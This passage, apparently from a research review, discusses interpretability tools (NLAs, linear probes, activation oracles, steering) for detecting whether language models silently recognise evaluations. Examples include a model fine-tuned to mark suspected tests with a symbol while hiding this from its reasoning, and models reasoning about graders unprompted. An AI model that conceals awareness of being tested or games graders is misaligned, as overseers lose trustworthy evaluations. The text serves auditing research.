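The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. To estimate the false alarm rate, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool. It flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers treated 4% as an approximate noise floor. With only 50 transcripts, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A flag rate only slightly above 5% is therefore hard to distinguish from noise, and the count of ten depends on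 the threshold the researchers chose.

Nobody can check a flag against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the measure indirectly. They introduced three changes that should make the model more or less likely to believe it was being tested, and checked whether the share of flagged transcripts rose or fell accordingly.

- **Real use.** They compared evaluations with real conversations, including some that Anthropic had flagged as harmful. The NLA flagged evaluations more often. This comparison has the weakness that Devbunova identified, since evaluations and real conversations also differ in format, although the grader's instructions tried to exclude descriptions that mention only the format.
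- **Steering.** They took the difference between activations on a prompt announcing a test and on a matching prompt that did not, and added it to the model's activations or subtracted it. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share. This shows that the NLA can detect the concept when it is strong. It is weaker evidence that the original flags were correct, because the researchers changed the same activations that the NLA then described.
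- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use. A chemistry exam question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Of the three checks, this one is the most convincing, because the researchers changed only the text and kept the task the same.

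Šekrst and Geld, who criticise NLAs in general, accept that these checks corroborate the measure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. A result of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, the only one where the model mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model mentioned one. This is partly because 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand will often miss the sentence that mentions the test. But the NLA's descriptions showed no sign of awareness even at tokens right next to such a sentence, so the NLA may also miss many thoughts that the model doesn't write down.

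Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to detect unspoken awareness, but say that linear probes might also work. Their steering direction could serve as one, since it is a difference between activations on labelled prompts. Scoring the same transcripts against it would take almost no extra work and would show how much the NLA adds.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to stop discussing evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning. The symbol therefore labels each prompt by whether the model believes it is being evaluated.

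They tried to predict the symbol from activations computed before the model wrote it, using ten linear probes, activation oracles, and 22 versions of the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely. None did reliably better than chance. All were built from the original Qwen, so none contained information about what the symbol meant. They did not test NLAs.

The symbol is an imperfect label because the model mostly used it for questions that look like exams. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to one set of multiple-choice questions but only 5.0% of answers to a set of harmful requests. The second figure rose to 94.3% when the instructions announced an evaluation. Training the model to keep quiet may also have changed how it represents the concept. But the researchers expected these obvious cues to make detection easier, so the failure suggests that all three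 methods would do poorly on subtler cases.

### From discovery to probe

When someone can produce the data, an unsupervised method and a probe can be used in sequence. A person names a concept suggested by a feature or a description, and then that person or a language model writes examples with and without it. A probe is easy to train on those examples and, unlike an NLA, needs so little computation that it can monitor every token of every conversation.

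*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) built an early version of this for images. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. Because CLIP represents words and images in the same space, they could automatically name each feature with whichever of 20,000 common English words had the direction most similar to the feature's. They then trained linear probes on the named features to classify images. A probe might recognise a ball pit, for example, from the features "colourful", "spheres" and "fence".

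The naming step was a weak point. Two features both got the name "tree" until the researchers added longer phrases to the vocabulary, which changed the names to "christmas tree" and "tree in field". Some features had no consistent meaning that people could identify. Rao and colleagues' probes take features as input, so they lose whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, and they detect categories that already had labels. An auditor would want a probe that detects a newly discovered concept directly from the activations, which would need new labels.

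Google DeepMind's 2025 study of harmful requests is a more recent example of features helping researchers train probes. Before the main comparison, classifiers built on features revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences and then trained linear probes, which outperformed the features. The team acknowledged that removing the differences slightly favoured the probes, which might otherwise have learned to detect the brackets. They also thought they could have found the problem without features, given more time.

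The hand-off is most likely to fail at the labelling step. Bazzani and Mossing describe an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 that used NLAs to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. A company might want a probe that detects this reasoning. If it labels activations using the NLA's descriptions, the probe will learn the NLA's mistakes. If it writes prompts that mention a grader, the probe may learn to detect the word, much as Devbunova's first probe learned to detect a format. The probe would need examples in which the model thinks about a grader but the text gives no sign of it, and nobody can label those with confidence.

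Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the half of an NLA that turns text back into activations could learn to produce a probe from a written description of a concept, without labels. An auditor could then type in "the model is reporting what the user believes" and get a probe for it. This is only a proposal so far, and Denamganaï's experiment gives a reason for caution. The text-to-activation half of the NLA in that experiment could barely tell a true description from one with a single false claim, and the difference between reporting one's own belief and reporting the user's is about as small.
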